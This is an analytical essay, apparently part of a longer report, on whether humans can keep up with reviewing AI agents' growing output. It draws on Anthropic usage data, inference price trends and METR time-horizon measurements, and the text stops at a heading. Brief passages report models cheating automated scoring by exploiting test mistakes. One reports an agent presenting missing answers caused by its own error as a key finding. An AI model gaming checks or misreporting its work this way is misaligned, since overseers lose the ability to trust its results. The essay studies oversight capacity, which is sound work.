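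The figure doesn't measure how many of the waits were useful. An agent is waiting for a person whether it has finished its job and sits in an open window or needs permission to delete a file. Hochstein (2026) also points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Employees have trouble telling agents' urgent requests from trivial ones. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they are bleeding or need a juice box opened. If all requests look alike, a busy person has to open each one to find out which matters, which leaves less time for review.

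Earlier figures show people stepping in less often. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a set of charts built on the company's reported data, shows runs of tool calls without human input growing from 9.8 calls in February 2025 to 21.2 that August, while human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Separately, Anthropic found that its staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect fewer interventions if agents improved, but also if users were tired or trusting.

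### Meta-work and meetings

Employees now spend part of their time running the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing work for other agents, building dashboards and monitoring, and documenting ways of working. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%.

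The percentages come from an automatic classifier that labeled a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Such short summaries leave out a lot, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. They are also shares of sessions, so employees don't necessarily spend 22% of their hours on meta-work. Building a dashboard isn't itself reviewing, although the dashboard may later help people review.

Employees are increasingly trying to automate oversight. Hochstein lists performance reviews for agents, loops in which one agent reviews another's output, and an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Some of the growth in meta-work therefore also adds to agent volume.

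Meanwhile, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without managerial duties spend 16% more. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth. Employees usually don't review agents' work during meetings, so they have less time for review while the amount of work to review is growing.

It is unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere. Anthropic's staff use their own company's product and know it unusually well, and one of them told the researchers that staff are under pressure to use it for everything. They probably also worry less about the cost of tokens than a customer would. The company published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Evidence on wider use is more limited but consistent with these findings. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and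 that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### Reading one week of output

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their interactive agents write in a week. They counted output tokens and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, or 20,000 tokens an hour. Hochstein gives the hours by department, and the other two columns can be calculated from those hours.

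| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week could get through about 40% of the agents' weekly output. In a normal working week with no other duties, they could read at most 9%. If they set aside four hours a week for reading, they would cover less than 1%. An accountant with the same four hours would cover about 9%.

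The assumed reading speed is close to the average of 238 words a minute across the studies Brysbaert pooled. Using 238 would raise the engineering figure from 424 to 445 hours, which makes no practical difference.

In most jobs, reading everything agents write would waste time, because agents write drafts that they later replace, repeat themselves and report on steps that don't matter. A marketing employee may need to read only the final text of a campaign, and an engineer only the finished change. By this reasoning, engineers need to do far less than 424 hours of review.

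However, the parts that do need review have to be read far more slowly than normal reading speed. At a careful inspection pace of 200 lines an hour, or roughly 2,000 tokens, an engineer who spent 40 hours a week inspecting code could cover about 80,000 tokens, less than 1% of what their agents write in that time. If more than 1% of the output is code that needs careful inspection, the engineer falls behind. The estimate leaves out everything that autonomous agents write, as well as the files and web pages that agents read, which a reviewer may need to judge a decision.

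These are departmental averages, and a few people running many agents could account for much of the total. A typical engineer may have considerably less to read than 424 hours.

### How fast each agent writes

The reading estimate also gives a rough idea of each agent's speed. If engineers and researchers together average between six agent hours per employee hour, the company's average, and 19, the research organisation's, each has 240 to 760 agent hours a week. Each also has 8.5 million tokens of output in that week, so an agent hour yields 11,000 to 35,000 tokens, or 3 to 10 a second. The researchers didn't design the two figures to be combined, so only the rough size of the result is meaningful.

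A person reads about five tokens a second, and one agent at Anthropic seems to write at about the same speed. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from the number of agents and the hours they run.

Commercial models can generate text much faster than this, commonly at 50 tokens a second or more. An agent that averages 10 tokens a second but generates text at 50 spends only a fifth of its running time generating. The rest of the time, it might be running tests, reading files or waiting briefly. Doubling the generation speed would cut the total time by only a tenth, letting the agent produce 11% more text in the same period.

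Besanson's estimates of thinking and tool time suggest a larger effect. If a step takes 30 seconds of thinking and three seconds of tool use, doubling the model's speed would shorten it from 33 seconds to 18 and raise volume by 83%. Both sets of figures could be right if Anthropic's token count leaves out the model's hidden reasoning, or if Anthropic's agent hours include much idle time. Until someone publishes the breakdown, the effect of faster models on volume could be anywhere from small to nearly proportional.

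### Large teams

Some projects use many more agents than an ordinary employee does. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. If each agent wrote 10,000 tokens an hour, which is near the bottom of the range for Anthropic's agents, together they would write 100 million tokens an hour. One person would need 5,000 hours to read that hour's output.

The volume of agents' work may not matter much in mathematics, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can test the final proof without knowing how the agents found it. It matters more when agents can change things outside the model as they work, because a sound final result doesn't undo a harmful step.

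A software project at Anthropic falls between these cases. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and Issac G., 2026) describes a sprint in August 2026 that shipped 3,000 changes to the company's chat service. The team ran it from a single Slack channel with Claude in every thread. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would have taken 500 hours, more than six people could work in two 40-hour weeks. The team could let agents try many ideas because load time is easy to measure. But load time doesn't show whether a change broke something elsewhere, so the team also needed guardrails.

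These examples show that the number of agents is the easiest of the four factors to increase. A company can start another thousand copies of an agent in minutes if it has the money and the provider has the capacity. How much money it needs depends on the price of inference.

### Price at constant capability

Providers usually charge per million tokens, with separate prices for input and output. Comparing today's average price with last year's would not separate changes in price from changes in model quality. Researchers therefore choose a fixed level of performance, such as a test score, and record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The change in that price over time is the trend in price at constant capability.

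When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it correctly answered 33% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell by a factor of more than 300 in 21 months, or a factor of about 27 per year.

These figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracked such milestones on six benchmarks in 2025. It estimated that the price for this one fell 40 times a year, by fitting a line through all the price drops instead of comparing the first and last. Across all the milestones, the annual fall ranged from 9 to 900 times. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI cautioned that they might not last. The range is too wide for planning, because a $1,000 job would cost $111 a year later at the slowest rate and $1.11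 at the fastest.

A price per token can also mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others. A model with half the price per token that uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of the whole test. It then estimates how this cost changed over time for models with the same score, using price data from April 2024 onwards.

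Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Across all models it fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two. The rate of decline also depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The evidence is weakest for software engineering, the field most relevant to coding agents. The estimate for the software engineering benchmark is based on only 21 prices from 19 models, and its margin of error includes the possibility that prices didn't fall.

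*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into tiers by price and fitted a separate trend to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. There was no clear decline in the flagship tier (models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens), where the fitted trend explained only 3% of the variation.

The flagship result is weaker than it looks because Du defines the tiers by price. A flagship model that drops from $15 to $3 leaves the tier, so the tier can never show a price below $5. Du also sorts the models inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a flagship but using it as the starting point of the middle tier's decline. Even in the cheaper tiers, the trends explain less than a third of the variation.

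Still, the main finding is plausible and doesn't contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues. Du tracks what buyers pay for a category of product, while Gundlach and colleagues track the cost of a fixed level of performance. A flagship can stay the same price each year while getting much better, as laptops often have. Du's data end in March 2026, so they exclude later models.

### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

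Buyers spend some of the saving from lower prices on longer reasoning. If they spent all of it on more of the same work, a fivefold fall in price would mean five times the volume. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose while the price of reaching a given score fell sharply. The newest models were larger and wrote much more before answering. On some models, a single run of the software engineering benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

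Longer reasoning produces more text to review, but not necessarily more actions or finished work. An agent may think three times as long and then make one edit instead of three bad ones. This could make review easier for people who check only the results, but anyone reading the reasoning would have three times as much.

Buyers also move to stronger models. A company that paid for last year's flagship can now get the same quality for much less. But if its competitors use the new flagship, it may prefer to pay the old price for better work. Du found that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average, but people still bought them. Competition can shrink this premium quickly. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15.

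People use some of the saving to do work that nobody would have done before. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, employees said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as extra dashboards and exploratory analyses. Claude mostly saved them time, but cheaper inference should have a similar effect on jobs that are barely worth doing at current prices. This extra work also needs review, but it may get less than its share because people rarely set aside time to check something that was worth doing only because it took little time or money.

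Inference prices may not limit how much interactive agents do. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for someone to answer, cheaper tokens don't make the person answer sooner. The agents do more only if the company runs more of them or lets each one work longer without an answer. Lower prices make both more tempting, and both reduce the share of agents' actions that people review.

### Chips, memory and power

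Supply also limits how much agents can do, whatever the listed price. Inference needs chips to do the calculations, memory to hold the model, and electricity for both. Each running agent also needs its own memory for the text it is working with, so an agent with a long history uses more than a short chat. Du notes that serving many users together lowers the cost per token, but that the available hardware sets a hard limit.

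When demand exceeds capacity, a provider can raise prices, cap each customer's use or make requests wait. Under caps or queues, a customer may see a low price and still be unable to buy all the tokens they want.

The reason for a fall in price therefore matters. If a provider accepts a smaller profit because a rival has undercut it, its chips can't generate more tokens than before, but if engineers reduce the computation needed for the same work, existing chips can serve more agents. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold.

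Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate this kind of progress by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep profits low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do three times as much work of the same quality after a year. Growth beyond that would need more chips and power, or a larger share of existing chips for agents. Du attributes essentially all of the fall in prices to software and model design and almost none to cheaper chips. The researchers therefore disagree about hardware, but they all find that efficiency has played a large part.

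### A fixed budget under a falling price

Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on agents. A million tokens of output costs $20, including the cost of the input the agents read, and an average task produces 50,000 tokens of output. Each task then costs $1, so the company can run 10,000 a month. A year later, the price of the same capability has fallen to a fifth. The table shows what the company might do with the same budget, assuming people read 20,000 tokens an hour.

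| Choice | Price per million tokens | Tokens a month | Tasks a month | Hours to read the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $20 | 500 million | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Same capability, same tokens per task | $4 | 2.5 billion | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Same capability, three times the tokens per task | $4 | 2.5 billion | 16,700 | 125,000 |
| Stronger model at the old price, three times the tokens per task | $20 | 500 million | 3,300 | 25,000 |

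After the same fall in price, agents can finish five times as many tasks or only a third as many. With a fixed budget, the amount of text depends only on the price of the model the company chooses, but the number of finished tasks also depends on how much text each one takes. Anyone forecasting review load from price alone would have to assume what buyers do with the saving.

The company may not have enough staff time to reach 50,000 tasks a month. If each task needs 3.3 interventions, as sessions at Anthropic did in December 2025, and each intervention takes two minutes, then 10,000 tasks need 1,100 hours of human input a month. That is the work of about seven full-time employees, and 50,000 tasks would need 34. A company that doesn't want to hire another 27 people has a strong reason to let its agents ask for input less often.

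Review also becomes more expensive relative to the work. Reading the 50,000 tokens from one task takes two and a half hours, which costs $125 if a reviewer is paid $50 an hour. That was 125 times the cost of having an agent do the task when it cost $1, and is 625 times the cost now that the price has fallen to 20 cents.

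## What measurements of task length imply for review

Agents can now take on much longer tasks than they could a year ago, which changes what reviewers have to check. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method in March 2025 and has updated its estimates since.

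### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours, METR counts it as a four-hour task.

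Next, METR has the model attempt every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Software scores each run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), and multiplying a task's length by a given factor always divides these odds by the same amount.

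Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 50% of 40-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 1). Its 80% time horizon is then eight hours, and its 50% time horizon is 40 hours. If making a task five times longer always divides the odds by four, the agent would succeed on only 20% of 200-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a company that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work needs a success rate close to 99%, and this agent fails half the tasks at its headline horizon of 40 hours.

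The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 40-hour task within a day. METR also times people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, so an employee who knows the code might need less time.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager can't tell from the horizon which group a new task belongs to.

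### From minutes to a working week

METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. On the enlarged set, the horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025.

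METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

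Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics partly by training them on problems whose answers software can check. Such training is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

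### How reliable the estimates are

METR has had few long tasks to work with. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Models also began to solve the hard tasks. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a METR staff member, counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model fails few tasks, the data barely constrain the upper end of its curve. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66, according to Understanding AI. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

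The longer tasks in the November update should help, but they are also harder to time, and errors in the human times affect every model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the estimates to allow for these errors. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. It might still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

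Cheating also makes horizons uncertain. A model can sometimes satisfy the scoring software without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the test. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. The scoring rule can change the horizon a lot. Suppose the agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours cheated in a fifth of its successful runs on 40-hour tasks. If METR counts those runs as failures, the agent's success rate at that length falls to 40%. Assuming cheating changes the odds of success by the same factor at every length, the horizon drops to about 25 hours. If METR leaves the runs out, the success rate is 44% and, on the same assumption, the horizon is about 31 hours.

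Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the shape of the curve. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, but let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes people, where METR had used a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

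Nguyen and Fithian's curve outperformed METR's at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and the two approaches nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that longer tasks need not follow the same pattern. There could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the roughly 30 hours the data covered, so a rise in horizon from 40 hours to 80 might be a small improvement in ability or a very large one. They also point out that 29% of the tasks lack a usable measured human time.

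I don't think these doubts overturn the basic finding. A factor-of-two error is large, but at the reported rate of growth it would shift the trend by less than four months.

### Results on real work

METR's time horizons may not apply outside its own tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for software to score. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

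Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) extends the test to newer models, and none of the six it covers met the employee standard.

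One of the failures would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions would have seen an interesting result. They would have had to ask why the runs were empty and check the settings to find the mistake.

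OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents do less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November the company released success rates, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks two to four hours long without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If success falls with length on these tasks too, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research work is at most a few hours.

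In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam used an index of many benchmarks to extrapolate METR's horizons to 1 September 2026 and got 26.7 hours for the best models. That was 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the roughly nine minutes implied by Google's. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

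An 80% horizon is a harsh measure of real work because some delegated tasks are impossible or lack essential information. If one task in five is like this, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%, however short the tasks. The 12-minute figure therefore doesn't show that agents are useless on longer tasks. But when people delegate real work, someone has to find failures in much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests.

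### The cost of checking relative to doing

Suppose a task would take a person T hours and reviewing the agent's version takes a fraction f of that time. A team with W reviewer hours can then cover:

tasks reviewed = W ÷ (f × T)

With 40-hour tasks, an f of 0.1 and one reviewer working 40 hours a week, each review takes four hours and the reviewer covers ten tasks a week. If the tasks take one hour instead, each review takes six minutes and the reviewer covers 400. In both cases the reviewer covers 400 human hours of work a week, because that total is W ÷ f and doesn't depend on T.

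Longer tasks therefore don't reduce the amount of work one person can review, as long as f stays the same. The work comes in fewer, larger pieces, so one careless review lets through the equivalent of a week's human work instead of an hour's.

An f of 0.1 is an assumption, and it could be too low. Suppose a person would write 1,000 lines of code in a 40-hour task. Inspecting them at a careful pace of 200 lines an hour would take five hours, an f of 0.125. If the agent writes 3,000 lines to do the same job, inspection would take 15 hours, and f would rise to 0.375.

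The fraction also depends on the kind of work. These values are illustrative, for a task of 40 human hours and one reviewer working 40 hours a week:

| Work to review | f | Time per review | Tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof that a program has checked | 0.01 | 24 minutes | 100 |
| Code with thorough tests | 0.05 | 2 hours | 20 |
| Code that needs some inspection | 0.1 | 4 hours | 10 |
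| Research plan | 0.5 | 20 hours | 2 |
| Legal advice that the reviewer must research afresh | 1 | 40 hours | 1 |

A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a proof, leaving the reviewer to check that it proves the intended statement. Tests can check code in a similar way, but only the behaviour they cover. Even automatic scoring can leave people with plenty to check. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Some of the delay comes from broken infrastructure, and some from people reviewing runs for cheating.

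Work is harder to check when the main risk is that something is missing. A lawyer can look up every case an agent cites, but has to do their own search to find a relevant case the agent left out. A research plan may look sensible and still lead nowhere, and the only sure test may be to run the experiment. In such work f can exceed 1, since the reviewer may have to redo the task and then work out where the agent's answer went wrong.

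As with individual actions, a few hard cases can use up most of the review time. If nine tasks in ten have an f of 0.01 and the tenth has an f of 1, the reviewer covers only about nine 40-hour tasks a week.

METR's tasks are near the top of the table because METR chose tasks that software could score. The longest horizons are therefore for work that is easiest to check. As companies give agents more work that depends on judgement, f will probably rise, and the agents will also make more mistakes. But f can fall sharply once an agent becomes reliable at a particular job. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

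### Failed tasks and tired reviewers

Repairs also take reviewers' time, as in the earlier example of 30-second reviews, and long tasks can need long repairs. Suppose the agent fails half of its 40-hour tasks, and each failure takes 12 hours to repair. The same person then spends an average of ten hours per task, four on review and six on repairs, so they can handle four tasks a week instead of ten. At an 80% success rate, they could handle about six.

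Few people can review carefully for 40 hours a week. Two 90-minute sessions a day, the limit used earlier for code review, come to 15 hours a week. At four hours per review, a reviewer can finish fewer than four tasks in that time, even if none needs repair. A four-hour review is also too long for one session, so the reviewer has to stop and later recall what they had understood.

Agents can easily produce more than this. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it does 200 human hours of work in a 40-hour week. At an f of 0.1, two such agents would fully occupy a reviewer who could review for all 40 hours. One agent running day and night would do 840 human hours of work a week, a review load of 2.1. These loads don't depend on task length, but the calculation assumes that the agent always has another task to start.

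### More steps between human contacts

An agent working at five times human speed finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours. If it acts every 30 seconds, it takes 960 actions before it hands back the result, compared with five in the login task. A person who reviews only the result won't see a mistake from the first hour until at least seven hours after it was made. If the reviewer has two four-hour reviews to finish first, the delay grows by eight working hours.

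Reviewers can check a long task partway through, but at every checkpoint they need time to understand what the agent has already tried. METR counts something as one long task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand short tasks, because a reviewer can judge each one separately. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

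The value of a checkpoint also depends on when agents go wrong. Imagine two agents that both fail half of their 40-hour tasks. The first has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. The second misreads the instructions at the start of half its tasks and never recovers. A check after the first tenth of the work could catch every failure by the second agent, but only about 13% of those by the first, because the rest haven't happened yet.

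Both agents have the same 50% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another re-analysis of METR's data, argues that researchers can't estimate the rate of failure within a task from time-horizon curves and need repeated runs of the same task to do so. Nguyen and Fithian's results show why repeated runs are informative. They found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right chance of success for each task.

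Much of the risk therefore seems to come from the particular combination of model and task, and less from bad luck in a single run. This makes rerunning a failed task with the same model less useful. An agent that has repeatedly failed at one kind of task will probably fail at it again, which could help a company decide where to put its checkpoints. But the agent would fail repeatedly whether it always misread the instructions or always got stuck on the last step, so the company would still need to look at where the failed runs went wrong.

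## How the review load could grow by 2028

The most detailed published starting point for a projection is Anthropic's engineering and research staff. Their interactive agents write enough each week to take one person 424 hours to read. If that person reads for a full 40-hour week, the review load is 10.6. If output then doubles every d months and nothing else changes, the load after t months is:

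load = 10.6 × 2^(t ÷ d)

Taking 10.6 as the figure for August 2026, the table shows where three growth rates would lead by August 2028, when t is 24.

| Output doubles every | Growth in two years | Hours to read one week's output | Review load | Share one person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | none | 424 | 10.6 | 9.4% |
| 12 months | 4 times | 1,696 | 42 | 2.4% |
| 6 months | 16 times | 6,784 | 170 | 0.6% |
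| 4 months | 64 times | 27,136 | 678 | 0.15% |

These scenarios describe one heavy user of agents, and most workers are far below the starting point. In the middle scenario, the user would need more than three years to read what their agents write in a week. The shares assume that the user does nothing but read. Someone who reads for four hours a week could cover only a tenth as much.

### Growth rates so far

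Commits at Anthropic have recently grown faster than in any of the three scenarios. Its engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. If that increase took the eight months to August, commits doubled every 3.4 months. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the company's study as comparing commits with the number six months earlier, which would mean they doubled every 2.6 months.

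Growth looks slower over a longer period. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on AI systems that help build their successors, describes an Anthropic chart in which code output per person reaches eight times its earlier level by 2026. The rise followed the release of Claude Code in early 2025. An eightfold rise over 12 to 18 months means output doubled every four to six months, which falls between the middle and fast scenarios.

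Agent hours grew fastest. They passed employees' hours in March and were about six times as high by August, so the ratio doubled at least about every two months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, puts the crossover in May, which would mean even faster growth.

That pace can't last long. Sixfold growth every five months would bring the ratio to about 33,000 agent hours per employee hour by August 2028. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so the company would have about 27 million agents running day and night. The growth in the spring and summer of 2026 looks more like a burst of adoption than a trend that would continue for two years.

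Google's figures point to slower growth, but they also show why some common measures are poor guides. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-written share of the company's new code was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, and has since reached 75%. If the total amount of new code stayed the same, the amount written by AI first doubled in about a year, as in the slow scenario. But a share can't exceed 100%, so from 75% it can grow by only another third. Any growth in AI-written code beyond that has to come from writing more code overall, which the share doesn't measure.

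### Departments with lower starting loads

Anthropic's other departments start much lower. The same three growth rates give these loads for August 2028:

| Department | August 2026 | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 0.30 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 19 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 0.65 | 2.6 | 10 | 42 |
| Finance and accounting | 1.08 | 4.3 | 17 | 69 |

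Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees as a group would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, a load of 0.5. One doubling would bring that to 1, the whole week, so even in the slow scenario they would no longer be able to read it all by August 2027. In the middle scenario, a lawyer in 2028 would have about the same load as an engineer in 2026.

A review load above 1 may matter more for lawyers than the much larger loads do for engineers. Engineers already can't read all the code, so they have had to find other ways to check it, such as running tests. Lawyers have no equivalent test for a contract, which makes the excess load harder to work around.

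### Changing one assumption at a time

The projection holds several things constant that could change. This table recalculates the engineer's load in August 2028 after one change at a time.

| Change | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 170 | 678 |
| Reviewers work twice as fast | 21 | 85 | 339 |
| A tenth of the output needs review, at reading speed | 4.2 | 17 | 68 |
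| A tenth of the output needs review, at code inspection speed | 42 | 170 | 678 |
| Supply limits growth to 9 times | 42 | 95 | 95 |

If reviewers work twice as fast without missing more, every load halves. This cancels one doubling of output, so it delays the growth in load by 4 to 12 months. To hold the load at 10.6 until 2028, reviewers would have to become 4, 16 or 64 times as fast, depending on how quickly output doubles.

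Doubling the number of reviewers would have the same effect, if a company could find enough good ones. Anthropic has been hiring fewer of the juniors who might become reviewers. According to Token Runner, the study shows that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% from early 2025 to mid-2026. Total technical hiring still grew, so the immediate supply of reviewers hasn't shrunk. The effect would come later, when the company needs experienced engineers who learned by doing routine work.

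Reviewing only a tenth of the output helps more, because it offsets 3.3 doublings. But that tenth is probably the part people can't skim. If they inspect it carefully at about 2,000 tokens an hour, a tenth of ordinary reading speed, the review takes as long as reading all the output at ordinary speed.

At Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for people, which could limit growth in the review load. If people remain this busy, they can't answer 16 times as many requests, so the middle scenario would require each answer to set off about 16 times as much work. Otherwise, output would stay roughly flat and the load would stay near 10.6. The average run of tool calls between human inputs at Anthropic more than doubled in the six months to August 2025, and four doublings at that pace would produce the middle scenario even if agents still spent most of each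 session waiting.

The supply of chips could prevent the fastest growth for most users. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, the same chips could do nine times as much work after two years. Sixteenfold growth would then need 1.8 times as many chips, and 64-fold growth about seven times as many. A single company can exceed this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but companies can't all do so at once.

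No change in the table brings the engineer's load below 1. Even if reviewers worked twice as fast and had to read only a tenth of the output at ordinary speed, the load would be 2.1 in the slow scenario and 34 in the fast one.

### Why time horizons don't give the growth in output

An agent doesn't write more per hour just because its tasks are longer, so the growth rate of METR's time horizons doesn't by itself show how fast the review load will grow. Those horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, and applying that rate to the review load would give about a hundredfold increase over two years.

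Suppose an agent works at five times human speed for a 40-hour week, so it does work that would take a person 200 hours. It could do 200 one-hour tasks or five 40-hour tasks, and might write the same amount of text either way. If a person needs ten minutes to brief the agent on each task, the short tasks take 33 hours of briefing and the long ones take 50 minutes. In the same 40 hours, that person could keep 48 agents busy with long tasks but only one with short tasks.

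Longer horizons therefore let one person start more agents, provided the company has enough money and useful work for them, but they don't determine how many agents the company will run.

METR's doubling time implies that time horizons grew 4.7-fold between December 2025 and August 2026, close to the 5.1-fold rise in Anthropic's commits per engineer. Better models probably contributed to the rise in commits. But the hours agents worked grew faster than either measure over the same period, and eight months of similar growth at one company is too little evidence to use one measure to forecast the other.

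### The case for fast growth

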